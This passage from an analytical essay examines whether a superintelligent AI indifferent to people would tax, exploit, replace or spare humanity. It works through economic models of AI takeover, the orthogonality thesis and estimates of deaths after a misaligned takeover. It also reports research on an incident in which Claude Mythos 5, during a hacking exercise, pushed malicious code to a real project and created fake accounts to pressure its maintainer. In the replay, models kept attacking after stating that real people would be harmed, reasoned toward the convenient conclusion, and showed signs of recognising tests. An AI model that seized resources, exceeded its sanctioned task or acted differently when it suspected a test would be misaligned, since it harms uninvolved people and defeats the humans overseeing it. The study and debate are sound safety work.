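| The AI has only one chance to take | *S* > *E* > *I* > *s* | When it is patient enough to pay in advance, or would rather look elsewhere |

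In every version, humans do best when the AI pays for its zinc. If humans can punish theft, the AI expects punishment and buys the zinc. But if punishing the AI would cost humans more than the zinc is worth, they will not do it, and the AI will steal the zinc.

In the next version the AI is too strong to punish, but equally strong rivals live nearby. If it steals everything, some of the humans move their production to a rival that takes less. The AI gets *S* once and only *s* in each later period. If it takes a smaller amount, the humans stay and it gets *T* every time. Let δ be the value to the AI of a payoff in the next period, as a fraction of the same payoff now. The AI takes the smaller amount if

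*T*/(1 − δ) ≥ *S* + δ*s*/(1 − δ),

which is the same as δ ≥ (*S* − *T*)/(*S* − *s*). Suppose *S* is 100, *T* is 40 and *s* is 10. The AI then needs a δ of at least 60/90, or about 0.67. If its δ is 0.9, taking 40 in every period is worth 400 to it, while stealing everything at the start is worth only 190.

The same inequality applies when there is only one AI and humans have nowhere to go. Here later payoffs fall to *s* because people who have lost everything have no reason to keep producing. Thompson takes this reasoning from the economist Mancur Olson, who argued that a secure ruler benefits from his subjects' prosperity because he lives off what they produce. Such an AI would tax humans like an autocrat rather than ruin them. It might also enslave them, but Thompson expects it to provide food, education and medical care if that increased their output. In Wright's terms, it would exploit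 people and therefore need them alive.

Thompson thinks a superintelligence would probably be patient, since it could back itself up and would have no natural lifespan. Some safety researchers propose designing AIs to care only about the near future, but Thompson warns against this because a short-sighted AI would gain more from stealing everything at once.

In the last version, the AI can take only once, so it has no stake in what humans produce later. Humans respond by making just enough zinc for themselves. The AI can't steal zinc that hasn't been made, so to get more, it has to pay first and wait. If the zinc is worth 10 to the AI when it arrives and ignoring humans is worth 8, the AI will pay as long as the delay reduces the zinc's value by no more than a fifth. Thompson adapts this version from a model of banditry in late precolonial west central Africa.

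He concludes that the worst outcome, in which the AI takes everything, will happen only if humans cannot credibly punish the AI, they cannot flee, and the AI is short-sighted.

### If the AI can replace human producers

In all of Thompson's proofs, the AI needs humans to produce the zinc. It can buy zinc, tax it or steal it, and in one version it can look elsewhere, but it can never take over the mines and run them with its own machines. The assumption that *s* is less than *T* rules this out. Thompson defends the assumption with comparative advantage, arguing that the AI could put its computing power to better use designing nanomachines or planning interstellar travel. That defence has the weakness described above, because people who mine zinc use land and energy that the AI could use for other things.

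Let *r* be what the AI earns in each later period if it takes the mines and runs them itself. It has to replace *s* with *r* in the inequality, so it now holds back only if δ ≥ (*S* − *T*)/(*S* − *r*). With *S* still at 100 and *T* at 40, the patience it needs rises quickly:

| What the AI earns per period after taking over (*r*) | Lowest δ at which it taxes humans instead |
|---|---|
| 10 | 0.67 |
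| 30 | 0.86 |
| 39 | 0.98 |
| 40 or more | No δ is high enough |

Once *r* is at least as large as *T*, the AI will take the mines however patient it is, because it gets more than the tax in the first period and at least as much in every later period. This worst outcome then occurs even if the AI has no rivals and expects to live forever.

Patience can even make an AI more dangerous to humans. Suppose the machines cost the AI 200 to build and then earn it 50 in each later period. If its δ is 0.9, replacing the humans is worth 100 − 200 + 450 = 350, which is less than the 400 it would get by taxing them. If its δ is 0.99, replacing them is worth 4,850 and taxing them only 4,000, so the more patient AI builds the machines. It could also tax people while it built the machines and take the mines afterwards.

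The other protections weaken in the same way. A rival AI has no reason to welcome refugees if its machines already do the refugees' jobs better. Humans can refuse to mine zinc, but they cannot withhold the ore or the sunlight, so an AI that can use these itself doesn't need to pay in advance. Thompson assumes that there is little to gain by stealing from people who have produced very little. That may be true of their zinc, but an AI that wants somewhere to put solar panels could still gain a lot by taking their farmland.

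Olson's ruler also depends on his subjects for most of his income, but an AI with its own industry would not. If that industry doubled ten times from the size of today's world economy, everything that humans now produce would be worth about a thousandth of its output. The AI would then lose more by slowing its growth slightly to keep the planet cool enough for humans than it would gain by taxing them at 100%.

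Thompson briefly considers a self-sufficient AI with no use for what humans own. He says it would have little reason to steal but might still harm people through pollution, and they could then pay it to pollute less. Such a deal seems unlikely to work, because the AI would refuse payment if it wanted nothing people had, and could take anything it did want.

The model is more convincing about the period before machines replace human workers. An AI that took control while it still depended on people for physical work would have good reason to keep miners and repair crews alive, but less reason to keep everyone else alive.

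### How much humans would have to offer or threaten

Mohseni works out how dependent an AI must be for trade to leave humans as well off as they were before AI. In this model, humans and an AI divide a fixed stock of resources. Let *x* be the humans' share. If the AI lost all human help, it would keep only a fraction θ of its productivity. An AI that cares nothing for humans gains from an agreement only if

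1 − *x* > θ.

The left side is the share of resources the AI keeps if it cooperates, and the right side is how much it could achieve with all the resources and no humans. If AI has made each unit of resources five times as productive in human hands, humans need a fifth of the total to live as well as before. If that fifth is also enough to sustain their workers and infrastructure, the AI gains by leaving it to them only if it would lose more than 20% of its productivity without them. The condition doesn't include the AI's overall capability, so an extremely capable AI that still needed people might keep trading when a much less capable one that could manage alone would not.

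People could survive on much less than they had before. If they needed only 1% of the resources to live and work, even an AI that would lose just 2% of its productivity without them would gain by keeping them. Mohseni's standard is therefore much stricter than survival, and his result does not imply that humans would die as soon as they failed to meet it. But if θ is 1, the AI loses nothing without humans, and it will not give them any share of the resources in trade.

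Humans could also keep their share by threatening an AI instead of being useful to it. Mohseni shows that if the AI doesn't need humans, they can keep their fifth only if they could destroy more than a fifth of what it would otherwise produce. If they could blow up 50 power stations, an AI with 100 would lose half its supply, but an AI with 100,000 would lose only 0.05%. The damage humans can do would have to grow as fast as the AI's industry to deter it equally well.

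An AI that still needed people might promise to keep providing for them later. Mohseni points out that a party whose power is rising cannot credibly make such a promise, since nobody will be able to enforce it once that party is stronger. People who foresaw this might attack the AI while they still could, which would give the AI a reason to strike first. Salib and Goldstein describe the same danger from the AI's side, since it can't be sure that humans will keep their promises to it. According to Mohseni, partnerships between species, which involve no promises, also often break down when one partner stops needing the other.

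## Would greater intelligence bring concern for weaker beings?

An AI that neither needed nor feared people might still leave them what they live on because it cared about them. Anyone who accepts the premise of Lack of concern has to explain why it would not. Some people think that a mind far more intelligent than ours would come to care about weaker beings because of its intelligence. If they are right, any superintelligence would be safe, whoever built it. Others hope that training will produce this concern, because today's AI systems seem to pick up human values from human writing. That would protect people only from systems trained in this way.

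### The orthogonality thesis

In his orthogonality thesis, Bostrom describes intelligence and final goals as "orthogonal axes along which possible agents can freely vary". He defines intelligence as skill at predicting, planning and choosing means to an end. He allows a few exceptions. For example, a very simple system may lack the memory to hold a complicated goal, and an intelligent system that strongly wanted to become unintelligent might not stay intelligent for long.

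The weak form of the thesis is that superintelligent minds with no concern for people are possible. The strong form is that nothing about intelligence makes such minds unlikely.

Yudkowsky, in *Orthogonality Thesis*, supports similar claims with a thought experiment. If aliens offered us a million dollars for every paperclip we made, we would have no special trouble working out how to make a great many. An AI that wanted paperclips for their own sake could reason the same way without the payment. At least one possible AI therefore pursues paperclips, and in his strong version of the thesis, it does not have to be twisted, inefficient or blind to anything to do so. Yudkowsky adds that we can infer nothing from this about what researchers will want to build.

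An unfriendly AI can be possible without being likely, but *A tale of 2.5 orthogonality theses* complains that people often go from calling it possible to calling it likely or almost certain. In a small poll, 14 of 16 people took the orthogonality thesis to mean that intelligence and goals have little or no relationship. With different wording, 10 of 13 chose answers about what is possible.

The argument about resources needs the strong form, not just the weak one, because it concerns the systems that people will actually build. Even the strong form only removes the hope that intelligence alone would make an AI care about people. Developers could still give an AI that concern on purpose, and most of them want to. Bostrom thought in 2012 that it would be easier to build an AI with a simple goal, such as counting grains of sand, than one with humanlike values. That was a reason to expect indifference,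 but it fits today's methods poorly, because developers start by training a model on an enormous amount of human writing.

### Moral facts and moral motives

Moral realists believe that some acts are wrong whatever anyone thinks of them. In a 2020 survey by David Bourget and David Chalmers, 62% of philosophers accepted this view or leaned towards it. If there are moral facts, a superintelligence might discover them the way it discovers facts about physics, and then act on them.

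An example in Derek Parfit's *Reasons and Persons* (1984) makes this more plausible. A man cares about his future pain in the normal way, except that he never cares about pain on a future Tuesday. He would choose agony next Tuesday over a mild ache on any other day. Parfit thought this preference was irrational, since nothing about Tuesdays makes pain hurt less. A realist can similarly argue that pain hurts just as much when someone else feels it, so a sufficiently rational AI would see that ignoring people's suffering is arbitrary.

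Bostrom replies that the man could still be brilliant at planning. He could book painful surgery for a Tuesday, find the best surgeon and save money by refusing the anaesthetic. Even if we call him irrational, he would probably still get what he wants. Yudkowsky makes the same point about a paperclip AI that could build a Dyson swarm. Defining "intelligence" so that only minds with reasonable goals have it would not make the AI any less powerful.

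An agent can also know a moral reason without being moved by it. Hume held that beliefs alone never motivate anyone, and that action also requires a desire. Bostrom's orthogonality thesis fits well with this view but doesn't depend on it. Even if moral beliefs do motivate, a stronger desire might override them, or an AI might become superb at engineering without forming any moral beliefs.

Many philosophers reject Hume's view and hold that anyone who sincerely judges an act to be wrong has at least some motive to avoid it. But an AI might predict what people call wrong without making that judgement itself, just as a historian can list the foods forbidden to medieval monks and still eat them. There is some evidence that people, too, can know what is considered wrong without being motivated to avoid it. In 2010 Maaike Cima and colleagues found that psychopathic offenders judged moral dilemmas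 much as other people do.

An AI might still reconsider its goals. Yudkowsky compares this to offering Gandhi a pill that would make him want to kill people. Gandhi would refuse it because he judges the result by his current values. For the same reason, a paperclip AI would refuse a pill that made it kind. Some philosophers doubt that rationality requires an agent to keep its goals. If they are right, a paperclip AI might change its goals, but it would need some reason to change them in our favour.

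Even an AI that found the moral truth and obeyed it might not spare us. If the right thing to do is to create as much happiness as possible, and the energy that supports one person could run a thousand happier digital minds, a perfectly moral AI might replace us. In *Why don't you care about the values of any entities*, an online note to their book, Yudkowsky and Soares quote the AI researcher Richard Sutton asking whether it is "so bad that humans are not the final form of intelligent life". They reply that they would welcome a future full of strange new minds. But they argue that most possible minds would not value such a future, so it will not come about just because the AI is intelligent.

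Even if moral realism is true, it may not protect us. To be protected, we would also need the AI to discover the moral facts and care about them more than about its other goals, and those facts would have to require it to leave us what we need.

### Whether ethics pays

Mark Waser, of the Digital Wisdom Institute, gives AIs a more practical reason to behave well. In *Waser's 3 Goals of Morality*, an agent with almost any goal decides to be ethical because others will then help it and not interfere with it. The community punishes unethical members, if only by refusing to cooperate with them. Waser concludes from evolution and history that cooperation and ethics are "stable attractors", states that agents tend to move towards and then stay in.

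This incentive works among agents that can help or hurt one another, but Hume's imagined species could do neither. In the inequality *G* − *C* > *V*, Waser's community raises *C*, the cost of taking, but does not change *V*, the AI's concern for people. An AI that behaved well for this reason would stop once people could no longer punish it or offer it anything. Waser's *Implementing a Safe "Seed" Self* also considers giving an AI moral emotions that it could no more rewrite than humans can rewrite theirs. That would raise *V*, but only because designers had built in that concern.

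A similar limit applies to *Emergent morality in AI weakens the orthogonality thesis*. The paper accepts that Hume's gap between facts and values leaves an AI's final goal open, but argues that the gap matters less for how the AI pursues that goal. An AI that works with people may well learn to keep its promises, since nobody would work with it otherwise. Once it could manage without people, whether it still kept its promises would depend on why it had learned to keep them.

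*No Strong Orthogonality From Selection Pressure* argues that competition among self-improving AIs will tend to favour those that value intelligence and open options for their own sake. If so, the strong form of the orthogonality thesis is false. But this would not help people, as the essay acknowledges, because an AI that valued intelligence above everything else would have an endless use for computers and electricity.

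### The widening circle of human concern

Human history seems to offer better evidence that intelligence brings concern. Britain banned the slave trade in 1807, passed a law against cruelty to cattle in 1822 and abolished slavery in most of its colonies in 1833. Peter Singer's *The Expanding Circle* (1981) explains such changes partly by how reasoning works. Someone who defends his conduct to others has to give reasons they can accept, so he cannot just say that his own interests matter more because they are his. Once he accepts that his neighbours' interests count as much as his own, he has no good reason to discount the interests of people outside his village.

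The computer scientist and nanotechnology researcher J. Storrs Hall argues in *The Age of Virtuous Machines* that humans became better because they became smarter. He expects this process to continue in machines, and argues that AIs will become wiser and more moral than we are because they will be free of our animal heritage. In his lecture *Ethics for Machines*, he thought it reasonable to expect that in 50 years AIs would be "essentially the only really moral creatures".

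The people who abolished slavery were not born cleverer than their great-grandparents, but they had more books and newspapers and could read what former slaves had written. Abolition is therefore evidence about the effects of knowledge, argument and politics rather than intelligence. Knowledge has not reliably widened concern either. At least eight of the fifteen men who met at Wannsee in 1942 to organise the murder of Europe's Jews had doctorates. People now know far more about animals' capacity to suffer than they did two centuries ago, but they kill more than 80 billion farmed land animals a year.

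Some groups also won better treatment because they could fight for it. Enslaved people in the French colony of Saint-Domingue freed themselves by force in the 1790s and founded Haiti. Chickens can't rebel or describe their treatment, and most have gained little from the widening of moral concern. In *The Ethics and Politics of Super-Intelligent Machines*, Hibbard (2005) describes ethics as a social contract that has gradually moved towards equality. He warns that machines could reverse this trend by ending the rough equality of intelligence among members of society. He thought people could prevent this by regulating the machines' goals.

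Where reasoning did widen human concern, it extended sympathy that people already felt. Charles Darwin thought that people first felt sympathy for members of their own tribe, because the social instincts had helped their ancestors to survive, and that they later extended it through reasoning to their nation and then to all peoples. A mind without any sympathy might understand Singer's argument perfectly and see no reason to act on it. Bostrom notes that an intelligent alien from a social species might well feel loyalty or care about its reputation, since it would have evolved, but that an artificial mind need not care about either.

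Hall is right that an AI need not inherit our greed or our desire to dominate others. But an AI that inherited neither our cruelty nor our sympathy would be indifferent to us, and the argument about resources is based on that indifference.

### Human values absorbed in training

The argument from training avoids this difficulty because it doesn't depend on a mind developing concern from nothing. Language models learn by predicting human writing, which is full of sympathy, apology and moral argument.

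Stuart Russell once imagined telling a superintelligence to cure cancer as quickly as possible. It gives everyone tumours, because that is the fastest way to test treatments. The philosophers Simon Goldstein and Cameron Domenico Kirk-Giannini argued in 2023 that language models are much less prone to this kind of mistake, because they understand what people mean and what they would object to. Thorstad tried Russell's example on GPT-4o, which was already no longer the best model. He asked it to suppose that it was a superintelligence whose only aim was to cure cancer quickly, and it listed sensible research plans. When he asked whether it would give everyone tumours, it said it would not, and that its goal would be to save lives and end suffering. Thorstad also expects that training on a wide range of situations will leave less room for bizarre goals, like that of the simple agent that collected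 keys and ignored the chests.

Heylighen goes further in *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) and concludes that the orthogonality thesis does not apply to language models. Any intelligent system has to work out which of countless facts matter to a decision, which is known as the frame problem. Heylighen thinks models manage this because they have absorbed human values along with human knowledge, and that a mind whose intelligence was separate from its values would be overwhelmed by the possibilities.

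This explains why a capable model needs to know what people value, but not why it would have to share those values. A fraudster, for example, succeeds by knowing well what matters to his victims. *A tale of 2.5 orthogonality theses* suggests that a system may be unable to model social behaviour well without acquiring some real sense of social responsibility. Nobody has shown this, though it would be very good news if true.

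Heylighen says the models have "acquired preferences" rather than inherent values. An animal's values come from its need to stay alive, and they guide its behavior whether or not anyone is watching. In his view, a model's values do not persist in this way outside its exchanges with users. He finds this reassuring, because a system that never had to compete for food has no drive to dominate. But an AI does not need such a drive to take farmland if the land is useful for its task. If its concern for people is also weaker when nobody is prompting it, that concern may be least dependable in long projects it carries out alone.

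Human values are not always kind, either. In *Evolutionary debunking and value alignment*, Dale and Saad note that people have often behaved very badly, and warn that giving AI our preferences "could just as easily cause catastrophe as prevent it". If a model learned from us how the strong should treat the weak, its training data would include descriptions of slaughterhouses as well as animal sanctuaries.

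### When models state a norm and break it

Thorstad's test shows how a model responds when asked about a terrible plan. In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, found out how a much stronger model, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5, had acted during a long task. The task was a hacking exercise in which the model had to retrieve hidden data from a simulated network. The test had internet access, and Anthropic's usual safeguards against hacking were off. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model took unsanctioned actions that affected real people or organisations in nine of 43 runs. In the worst case, it submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to press the maintainer to accept it. UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026) reports that no real-world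 harm resulted.

The institute's researchers then replayed the attack with simulated tools (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026, *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*). They stopped the replay just before the model submitted the malicious code and inserted as many as 16 pieces of information into the written summary of earlier work that the model relies on during a long task. These indicated that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the exercise, and that the model was on the real internet. The researchers then either let the model continue or asked it about the maintainer.

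With about four additions, Mythos 5 wrote more often than not that an attack would harm a real person and was outside the exercise. Yet it kept attacking at the same rate, and with all 16 additions it attacked in every run. An earlier section distinguished a careless farmer, who would save the fawn in his meadow if someone warned him, from an indifferent one, who would keep mowing. By that test, the model behaved like the indifferent farmer, because it kept attacking even though it could explain what was wrong with doing so.

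When the researchers also added a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK", the model attacked in only 3 of 25 runs, so it responded far more to a prohibition than to information about harm. People can benefit from an AI that obeys prohibitions, but only if they foresee the harm and forbid it in time.

The model may not have been completely indifferent. It often claimed that the maintainer was simulated, sometimes for very poor reasons. One was that the project contained a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant, although many human programmers keep such files. Every clearly invalid reason that Järviniemi and colleagues found favored the conclusion that the maintainer was not real and the attack could therefore go ahead. They call this motivated reasoning, and people who care about others also do it when they want something badly enough. But in many runs the model attacked without any explicit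 thought about real-world harm.

Six of the seven models in this part of the study, including Mythos 5, frequently attacked in situations where they said, when asked, that attacking would harm real people. The exception was Claude Opus 5.5, a newer model. Järviniemi and colleagues also placed eight models in 100 other simulated hacking exercises and recorded how often each one tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider.

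| Model | Runs with an attempted delivery | Main reason it gave when it held back |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 60% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-6 Astra | 32% | Harmful or not allowed |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% | Harmful or not allowed |
| Claude Opus 5 | 1% | Harmful or not allowed |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | Harmful or not allowed |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0% | Harmful or not allowed |
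| GPT-5.5 | 0% | Practical obstacles |

GPT-5.5 never attacked, but this is weak evidence of concern for weaker beings because it held back mostly when it expected to fail. The Claude models released after Mythos 5 attacked far less, usually because they judged that attacking was wrong. OpenAI's models attacked more with each new version, though the figure for GPT-6 Astra is hard to interpret because it stated in 89% of runs that its tool results were fake.

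The improvement in the newer Claude models may be smaller than it looks, because they were much more likely than Mythos 5 to suspect that someone was testing their alignment. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and AISI disagree over whether better training or awareness of being tested explains the change. Järviniemi and colleagues say they can't confidently credit the improvement to better alignment.

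These results are strong evidence against the idea that an AI that understands morality will act on it, at least for current models. They also count against Hall's expectation that smarter systems will behave better. Mythos 5 is more capable than Opus 4.8 but attacked far more often. OpenAI's models also attacked more as they became more capable, though the later Claude models attacked less. How developers train a model seems to matter more than how intelligent it is, unless the later Claude models behaved well only because they suspected a test.

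The results are much weaker evidence about a superintelligence. All of them come from hacking exercises, where the task is to break into systems, and Järviniemi and colleagues do not claim that they apply elsewhere. Developers may also learn to train models whose conduct matches their stated judgements, and they can start by studying failures like this one. But a superintelligence would be better than any current model at recognising a test, so its good behaviour in tests would be weaker evidence of what it would do with real power.

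A superintelligence would have more opportunity to do harm when its training failed. Transformer's *Claude Mythos knows when it's breaking the rules* reports that Anthropic described Claude Mythos Preview, announced in April 2026, as its "best-aligned model" and also the one that probably posed the greatest alignment-related risk. The company compared it to an expert mountain guide, who is more skilled than a beginner but leads climbers to more dangerous places.

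## How little concern would be enough to spare humanity

An AI with some concern for people would weigh that concern against the resources it would give up by sparing them. Several researchers think those resources would be a tiny fraction of everything the AI could ever own. If so, the AI might spare people even if its concern for them were far too weak to keep it honest or obedient.

Yudkowsky thinks people put too much weight on how small a share of resources humanity would need. In the MIRI essay on sunlight, he compares asking an AI to give up Earth's tiny share of the Sun's light to asking the French billionaire Bernard Arnault for $77 of his $170 billion. Arnault would not miss the money, but he has no reason to send it to you. If he spent $77 at a time on random things, he would be broke after about two billion payments, and there are far more things than that to buy. He could still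 buy a $77 cookie if he wanted to, but Yudkowsky remarks that this depends almost entirely on his wanting to and very little on his having $170 billion.

Christiano starts from equally small fractions but is more hopeful. In a 2023 comment on Soares's post *But why would the AI kill us?*, he guessed that killing humans would gain an AI between a trillionth and a billionth of its resources. A trillionth of humanity's resources is about $100 a year. Christiano thinks most societies would spend much more than that on many things they barely value, such as treating fictional characters well or respecting gods they are fairly sure do not exist.

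Yudkowsky, Soares and Christiano all accept that people die if an AI has all the power and is wholly indifferent to them, which means *V* is zero in the inequality *G* − *C* > *V*. Yudkowsky was answering people who thought the size of the solar system would protect us from such an AI, and Christiano does not defend that view. In the discussion under Yudkowsky's post, Soares wrote that the post covered only AIs that are "utterly indifferent", and that it takes a further argument to show that an AI would be like that. The dispute is over how likely *V* is to be zero, or so close to zero that a billionth of the AI's resources outweighs it.

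### Where the price comes from

Sunlight is the smallest sacrifice the AI would have to make to spare humanity. A civilisation starting from Earth could reach roughly 10²¹ stars, so leaving humanity the whole Sun forever would give up a negligible share of them. Delay would be a much larger loss, because the expansion of the universe carries distant galaxies out of reach while the AI waits.

Ord (2021), in *The Edges of Our Universe*, calculates that the most a civilisation could ever affect is a region containing about 20 billion galaxies, with a radius of between 16 and 17 billion light years. If probes travel at nearly the speed of light, setting out a year later shrinks that radius by about one light year. Volume grows with the cube of the radius, so the region loses roughly one part in five billion of its volume. Ord (2020), in *The Precipice*, gives the same figure and uses it to argue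 that humanity has no need to rush into space.

At this rate, a five-year delay would lose a billionth of everything within reach, and a 44-hour delay would lose a trillionth. Christiano's range therefore corresponds to a delay of between two days and five years. His best guess was that keeping Earth liveable would cause a delay closer to a month than a year. On MIRI's picture of very fast progress, which he finds implausible, he said the delay would be hours or days. People who expect the most explosive growth should therefore expect an AI to lose the least by sparing us, since an AI that can build anything in a week would lose little time by building it somewhere else.

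Delay would lose the AI more if other civilisations were also spreading through space. Suppose each keeps whatever it reaches first and the nearest started a billion light years away. A year's delay would then lose the AI about one part in 300 million, some 17 times as much as before.

### Earth, shelters or digital copies

An AI could keep people alive without keeping the Earth as it is. In his 2025 notes on deaths from AI takeover, Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety nonprofit Redwood Research, compares three ways it might preserve people. It could leave the planet habitable and do most of its building in space. It could move people into shelters and then let industry ruin the planet. Or it could scan people's brains and run the copies on computers.

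The table converts his guesses into shares at Ord's rate, and into what the same share of Arnault's fortune would be.

| What the AI preserves | Delay | Share of reachable resources | Share of $170 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| A habitable Earth | Probably under a year | Under 1 in 5 billion | Under $34 |
| People in shelters | Probably under a month | Under 1 in 60 billion | Under $3 |
| Digital copies only | About two days | About 1 in a trillion | 17 cents |

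Greenblatt gave the delays for Earth and for shelters. For digital copies he instead guessed a trillionth of resources, which is equivalent to a delay of about two days. But in the discussion under his post, he said that scanning everyone might delay the AI about as much as sheltering them, because rounding people up would take most of the time in both cases. An AI could let its industry grow at full speed until it could build shelters, pause while it moved people in, and then resume growing.

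An AI that used as few resources as possible to keep humans alive would therefore have no reason to choose the option most people would want. It might save eight billion people but no forests. Many people would also regard being scanned as dying, whatever happened to the copy. Greenblatt counts it as death if the person did not consent and would not accept it after reflection, and a copy that nobody ever runs is dead on any view.

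Even generous treatment would leave people without a say in the future. *Permanent Disempowerment is the Baseline* predicts that AIs with at least a slight regard for human welfare would probably let people live well on modest resources but never let them regain control. Yudkowsky and Soares think this outcome is unlikely and would be a tragedy on a cosmic scale.

### How likely is exact indifference?

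Christiano doubts that anyone can be confident that less than a billionth of an AI's concern would be for humans. He argues that an AI's preferences will probably be messy, and that it could come to care slightly, in many ways, about the civilisation that made it and that it has dealt with all its life. He knows of no intelligent system that reliably lacks such concern. He could accept an estimate of 50% for the chance that an AI would care a little, but he considers 10% too low.

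Humans are a powerful species that cares a little about weaker ones. By the estimate given earlier, the world spends about 0.15% of its economic output on protecting nature, which is 1.5 million times as much as a billionth of that output. This shows that a powerful mind can keep a slight concern for weaker beings, but it is poor evidence of how often one would, because humans are only one species and evolved as social animals that raise helpless young.

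Yudkowsky's argument for expecting an unlimited appetite also gives some support to Christiano's view. The earlier calculation gave each of an AI's hundred goals a 1% chance of being insatiable, which made it likely that at least one was. If each goal also has a 1% chance of including some concern for people, it is just as likely that at least one does. But 1% may be too high for concern, because almost any goal can be insatiable, while only goals that involve people can include concern for them.

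Soares takes nearly the opposite view from Christiano. In *But why would the AI kill us?*, he writes that making an AI care "a tiny bit" is "almost as hard as the entire alignment problem", if the concern has to last as the AI becomes more capable and reflects on its own goals. Yudkowsky and Soares give their reasons in *Won’t AIs care at least a little about humans?*, an online note to their book. An AI that behaves well 95% of the time may have different values that happen to produce good behaviour in the situations its developers tested, so its behaviour doesn't prove that it holds human values even weakly. They also doubt that an AI would pick up a little concern for every idea in its training data, a habit they suspect is peculiar to humans and connected with peer pressure and our tribal past.

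Whether Soares is right depends on which part of alignment is hard. If the hard part is getting an AI to value the right thing at all, he is right, because concern for the wrong thing doesn't help, whether it is faint or strong. But developers also need the AI's concern to be strong. Concern for people has to outweigh everything the AI could gain by seizing power to stop it from doing so, but only has to outweigh a short delay for the AI to spare people afterwards. Training could easily produce too little concern to prevent a takeover but enough to spare people after one.

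Present experiments cannot show whether a model has the slight concern for people that might be enough to spare humanity. When Claude Mythos 5 attacked a software project that it could describe as belonging to a real person, holding back might have meant failing its task. The attack is evidence that its concern was weaker than its drive to finish, but a model with concern a billionth as strong as that drive would have behaved the same way. To detect such slight concern, researchers would have to give a model a choice in which sparing someone would barely interfere with its task, and then rule out that it was only doing what it expected the researchers to like.

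### Greenblatt's estimate

Greenblatt puts numbers on this, assuming that misaligned AIs have already taken over. He calls his notes low-effort and the subject very speculative, but the notes show which guess matters most.

He gives an 85% chance that the AIs would have at least a small motive to keep people alive, either because they care or because someone else rewards them for it. He puts the chance that such a motive would not be enough at 20%, so the chance that people are spared is 0.85 × 0.80, or 68%. He also sees perhaps a 30% chance of a much larger motive, for which the AIs would devote more than a thousandth of their resources to keeping people alive. That would overcome most of the obstacles. Including this possibility lowers the chance that the motive is not enough from 20% to about 15%, and raises the chance that people are spared to 0.85 × 0.85, or about 72%.

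The remaining 28% combines a 15% chance that the AIs have no motive to spare humanity and a 13% chance that they have one but it fails. Greenblatt lowers this slightly because the AIs might not want rapid industrial growth, which leaves about a 25% chance that industrial expansion kills a large fraction of humanity. That 25% includes a 15% chance that it kills everyone, which he estimates by judgement rather than by a separate calculation. Other causes of death, covered in the next section, bring his total for extinction to about 25%.

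The result depends far more on the 85% chance of at least slight concern than on anything else. One reader of the notes followed the same reasoning but could not put that chance above 10 to 15%. The table keeps Greenblatt's 15% chance that a motive fails and changes only the chance that the motive exists.

| Chance of at least a small motive | Chance that industry kills a large fraction of people |
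|---|---|
| 85% | 28% |
| 50% | 58% |
| 15% | 87% |
| 10% | 92% |

After further thought, Greenblatt raised his estimates in the discussion to about a 35% chance that industrial expansion kills more than half of humanity and about a 25% chance that it causes something like extinction.

### What could defeat a small motive

If the AI can reach 10²¹ stars, losing one in 60 billion of them to a month's delay means losing about 17 billion stars. A critic in the same discussion argued that caring slightly about something doesn't imply spending a small percentage of one's resources on it. Someone who values a peach at $5 and an apple at 5 cents buys only peaches, rather than making 1% of his fruit apples.

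Suppose an AI valued each living person as much as a whole star put to its favourite use. Even with that much concern, it would delay its plans by only about two weeks to save all eight billion people. If building shelters for them meant a month's delay, it would let people die.

Greenblatt replied that he meant a different kind of caring, a willingness to give up a billionth of one's wealth even after learning that it is enormous. Humans often care in this way. He thinks even people with fairly utilitarian views would not kill everyone on Earth to gain one more galaxy. His critic thought this might describe humans but would be strange in an advanced AI, because ignoring large differences in scale would make the AI worse at many other tasks.

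Both views describe possible AIs. An AI that values every additional star equally would have to care enormously about people before it would delay its expansion by even a month to spare them. If an AI gains less and less from each extra galaxy, or has something like a rule against killing those already here, it would need to care only a little. Christiano's comparison with the $100 people spend on things they barely value applies only to this second kind of AI, so anyone who expects the first kind should not be reassured just because sparing humanity would require a small sacrifice.

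An impatient AI would need to care more about humans to spare them. Ord's rate applies to an AI that values a galaxy in ten billion years as much as one today. If an AI valued everything 1% less for each year it had to wait, a month's delay would lose it about one part in 1,200 of the value it could gain, which is 50 million times the loss for a patient AI. Earth would also be the most useful place for an AI in a hurry, because all the factories are already here. Greenblatt points out that an impatient AI would have less reason to take over the world and more reason to accept a deal from humans.

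Competition between AIs could do even more damage. Suppose two AIs each own half of all industry and double their holdings every month. If one pauses for a month to shelter people, it ends up with half as much as its rival, or a third of the total. If those shares last, it has lost a sixth of everything, ten billion times what it would have lost by pausing for a month with no rival. The AIs could avoid this by agreeing to pause together, and each would lose almost nothing, but they would have to trust each other or be able to check that the other had paused. Christiano thought in 2023 that conflict of this kind was the most likely reason for humanity to die after a takeover.

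An AI that cared slightly about people might still neglect them. Greenblatt observes that people and organisations are bad at acting on extremely small priorities unrelated to their main work. A shipping company might gladly pay $100 a year to save a rare snail near one of its docks, but that would not cover the time it took a manager to find out about the snail. A superintelligence could think with much less effort, and might plan its growth in enough detail to notice a saving of a billionth. Greenblatt considers it unlikely that an AI would know it cared slightly about people and never help them.

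### Concern for something that only resembles humans

An AI that wanted humans around might be satisfied with a substitute that took fewer resources or suited it better, as a child who wants a dog may be happy with a toy one. One reader of Greenblatt's notes imagined crude simulated people constantly praising the AI's work. That would not be an absurd result for a system trained to earn human approval.

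Soares thought it moderately likely that an AI would care a tiny bit about something rather like humans, but he did not count it as survival if the AI then built an improved imitation of us. He compared this to a wildlife lover with power over nature, who might want to get rid of parasites that eat animals alive and would still say he had preserved the environment. An AI fond of humans might similarly alter them.

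Yudkowsky and Soares give other examples of slight concern gone wrong. The AI might grant every human wish within a small energy budget, until somebody wished for the end of humanity. It might enforce the values of the 2020s forever. Or it might value all animals nearly equally and build a paradise for nematodes, the most numerous animals. Yudkowsky and Soares use these examples to show how many kinds of concern there are and how few would suit us, and do not predict any of them.

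*Niceness is unnatural* argues that human kindness evolved because it tended to help people leave descendants, and that it depends on many details of how our minds happen to work. A very different mind would probably differ in those details, and the result might not be anything we would call kindness.

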